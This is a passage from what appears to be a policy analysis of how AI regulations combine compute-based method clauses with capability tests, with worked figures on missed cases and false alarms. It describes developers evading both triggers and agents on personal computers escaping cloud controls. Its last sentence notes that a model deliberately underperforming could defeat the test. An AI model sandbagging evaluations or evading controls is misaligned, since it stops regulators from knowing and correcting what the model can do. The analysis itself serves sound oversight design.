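Reinforcement learning adds 83 percent to A's pretraining compute and 38 percent to B's, so the added compute would count in full in both cases. The transcripts add only 4 percent to C's, so they would not count in full. But the calculation concerns general prediction error, and a model can learn to use tools without predicting text much better. Pistillo and Villalobos cite an example in which extra training that used 0.1 to 1 percent of the pretraining compute greatly improved a model's performance on particular tasks.

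They make two other proposals for models that learn from a teacher. One would regulate the student whenever the teacher is above the compute threshold, however small the student is. C's team would then have to file if its teacher had passed the threshold. The other would divide the threshold by about ten, because they estimate that learning from a teacher can reduce a developer's compute by about that factor. C used 5.2 × 10^24 operations in total, so it would be above the reduced European threshold of 10^24 but below the reduced American one of 10^25.

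Pistillo and Villalobos also describe a developer that trains a large teacher but puts only a smaller student on the market. The teacher rule would cover that student, provided the authority checked for models that companies keep internal.

The scaffold in history E is harder to deal with because its effect may come partly from extra compute. An agent that retries a task ten times uses about ten times as much. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that running a model with 100 to 1,000 times the usual compute can replace about 99 percent of its training compute. If the new scaffold did this, E might perform like a model trained with 6 × 10^26 operations, well above every threshold in the table. Heim was more skeptical in 2024, expecting that improvements after pretraining would not let a model catch up with models that had used many times more compute. Pistillo and Villalobos call their estimates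 rough because the experiments behind them were not designed to measure these savings.

Even a rule that counted this extra compute would have to specify who files. Ansari distinguishes the developer of a model from the company that runs it, the person who uses it, and anyone who fine-tunes it or builds a scaffold. The paper rates 20 ways of overseeing models in use and finds that companies already have the basic technology for 15. But these methods work only if the company running the model cooperates and the user has limited means to get around them. An agent running on a person's own computer could escape cloud companies' controls entirely.

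The game program's category also depends on the number format used in training. Scher and colleagues count either the operations performed or the equivalent number of 16-bit operations, whichever is higher. At 16 bits, the run would total 10^22 operations, exactly at the threshold, and need neither a report nor approval. If the laboratory used 32-bit numbers, each operation would presumably count as two, so the run would total 2 × 10^22 and need both. *International Agreements on AI Safety* lists a treaty proposal by Miotti and Wasil with a threshold of 10^21, a tenth of what the game program used. A treaty with that threshold would need an exemption for narrow systems.

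### Four ways to combine two triggers

A drafter who cannot find one good rule can combine two. Suppose, using invented numbers, that developers carry out 1,100 training runs in a year and the authority wants to know about 100 of them. A method clause catches 80 percent of these relevant runs and wrongly catches 10 percent of the others. A capability test catches 70 percent of the relevant runs and wrongly catches 5 percent of the others. For now, assume that the two triggers make their mistakes independently.

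The table separates runs declared to the authority before training from those that become subject to the full set of legal duties, such as audits and security rules.

| Rule | Heard about before training: relevant | Heard about before training: other | Full duties: relevant | Full duties: other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method clause alone | 80 | 100 | 80 | 100 |
| Capability test alone | 0 | 0 | 70 | 50 |
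| Either | 80 | 100 | 94 | 145 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 56 | 5 |
| One after the other | 80 | 100 | 56 | 5 |
| Presumption open to rebuttal | 80 | 100 | 72 | 30 |

Under an "either" rule, a relevant run goes undeclared only if both triggers miss it. The method clause misses 20 percent of relevant runs and the test misses 30 percent, so both miss 0.2 × 0.3, or 6 percent, and the rule catches 94 percent. An irrelevant run is exempt from filing only if both triggers exclude it, which happens 0.9 × 0.95, or 85.5 percent, of the time. The other 14.5 percent of irrelevant runs are false alarms.

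Compared with the method clause alone, the "either" rule triggers filings for 14 more relevant runs, along with 45 more unnecessary filings. If each filing took 300 hours, companies would spend about 1,000 hours on unnecessary paperwork for each extra relevant run. That may be acceptable for a possible escape or weapon risk. But the 14 extra runs are identified only after training, when someone has tested the model.

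Each further trigger brings less benefit. A third one that caught half of the relevant runs and 5 percent of the others would add three relevant runs and about 43 unnecessary filings, for totals of 97 and 188.

Brundage and colleagues suggest a version of the "either" rule for deciding which companies need audits, with "multiple sufficient thresholds", one for general ability and others for specific dangers. To reduce unnecessary audits, they mention letting expert regulators grant quick exemptions. They expect people to disagree about whether missed cases or false alarms are worse.

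A "both" rule catches 0.8 × 0.7, or 56 percent, of the relevant runs, because they must meet both conditions. It wrongly catches only 0.1 × 0.05, or 0.5 percent, of the others. About 92 percent of the runs it catches are relevant, compared with 39 percent under "either". The difference grows when relevant runs are rare. With only 10 relevant runs alongside the 1,000 others, 53 percent of the filings under "both" would be relevant, compared with 6 percent under "either".

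That precision is valuable when the consequence is severe. Heim argues that stricter requirements call for higher and more exclusive thresholds, which would support a "both" rule for a ban. A "both" rule is a poor choice for a declaration duty, because the authority would miss 44 of the 100 relevant runs and learn of the rest only after the test.

Applying the method trigger first and the capability trigger second solves the timing problem. Every developer that meets the method clause files a notice before training, and testers later examine only those models. The full duties apply to the same runs as under "both", but the authority learns of 80 relevant runs before training starts and needs 180 tests instead of 1,100.

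This arrangement has the most support in the literature, usually with compute as the first step. Heim argues that a crude measure of risk should lead only to light, provisional requirements, while a better measure can justify heavier, lasting ones. The California Report concludes that regulators should not use training compute alone and that it may work best as an easily applied first screen. It also agrees that a single threshold is inadequate because AI systems pose different kinds of risk, and it recommends that legislators be able to replace a measure as well as change its value. Ansari accepts compute thresholds as a first screen but thinks regulators also need to oversee models in use.

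Company size could also serve as the first screen, but the California Report warns against general measures such as headcount. These could miss influential AI developers with small staffs and cover large companies in other industries that are only experimenting with AI. Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal avoids much of this problem by counting only spending on advanced AI research and development.

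A staged rule's weakness is that nobody tests a run that the first trigger missed. If the first trigger were the reinforcement learning clause, the authority would never test the imitator or the old model with its new scaffold. The first trigger should therefore be broad. If a looser clause, covering any training on multi-step tasks, caught 95 percent of relevant runs and 30 percent of the others, about 67 relevant runs and 15 others would have full duties after the test, compared with 56 and 5 under the narrower trigger. The authority would need 395 tests, and 300 developers would file unnecessarily, though most would have nothing more to do.

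Under a rebuttable presumption, a developer that meets the first trigger has the full duties unless it proves that its model falls below the capability threshold. This differs from a staged rule when the test result is unclear. Suppose that, of the 80 relevant models the method clause catches, 56 score clearly above the threshold, 16 have uncertain scores and 8 score clearly below. Under the staged rule, the authority must show that a model is above the threshold, so only 56 have the full duties. Under the presumption, the developer must show that its model is below, so the 16 uncertain models also have them, for a total of 72.

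The same applies to harmless models. If 5 of the 100 score clearly above the threshold, 25 are uncertain and 70 score clearly below it, the presumption leaves 30 with duties they do not need. GPT-5.6 Sol would be an uncertain case, because METR's estimates for it fell on both sides of 16 hours. Its developer would keep its duties under a presumption but could avoid them under a staged rule.

Heim supports the compute presumption in the EU AI Act, the main legal example of this approach. For the American executive order, he similarly proposes letting companies relax security measures after showing that their model is below a certain capability level or otherwise safe enough.

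Every rule that begins with a filing depends on developers filing when they should. The California Report, citing New York's experience with an earlier AI policy, warns that few companies may visibly comply if they alone decide whether a rule applies to them. The risk is greatest for a method clause, because outsiders can check compute more easily than training methods.

### When one evasion defeats both triggers

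The 94 percent figure depends on the assumption that the triggers miss different runs for unrelated reasons. A developer that wants to avoid filing could defeat both by training its agent by imitation, so that the method clause does not apply, and then testing it with a poor scaffold, so that it scores below 16 hours.

In the worst case, the test misses every run that the method clause misses. The "either" rule then catches 80 percent of the relevant runs, the same as the method clause alone, and the test adds only false alarms. In the best case, the triggers never miss the same run, and "either" catches every relevant run. If the triggers miss runs independently, the result lies between these extremes. The "both" rule instead catches more runs when the misses overlap, with 70 percent caught under complete overlap and 50 percent under none.

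Partial evasion also has a noticeable effect. Suppose the developers of 10 of the 100 relevant runs deliberately avoid both triggers. To keep the overall miss rates the same, the method clause must miss 10 of the remaining 90 runs and the test must miss 20. If those misses are independent, both triggers miss about two of the 90. The "either" rule then catches about 88 percent of the relevant runs instead of 94, and the 12 or so it misses include all 10 whose developers avoided the triggers.

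The authority can reduce this problem by pairing triggers that a developer cannot avoid with the same change. A clause naming reinforcement learning pairs poorly with a compute threshold, because switching to imitation avoids the clause and also uses less compute. Among the five histories, a rule that applied to reinforcement learning or to more than 10^25 operations would cover A, B and D, the same three as the clause alone. Pairing the clause with the 16-hour test instead would also cover the old model with its new scaffold.

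Who runs the test also matters. The California Report points out that outsiders may be able to reproduce a developer's risk tests. If independent testers chose the scaffold and the number of attempts, a developer that had disguised its training method could not also arrange a low score. The testers could also test a random sample of undeclared models, giving the authority some chance of finding a run the method clause missed. A model that deliberately underperformed could still defeat the test, and if its training had also avoided the method clause, neither trigger would catch it.
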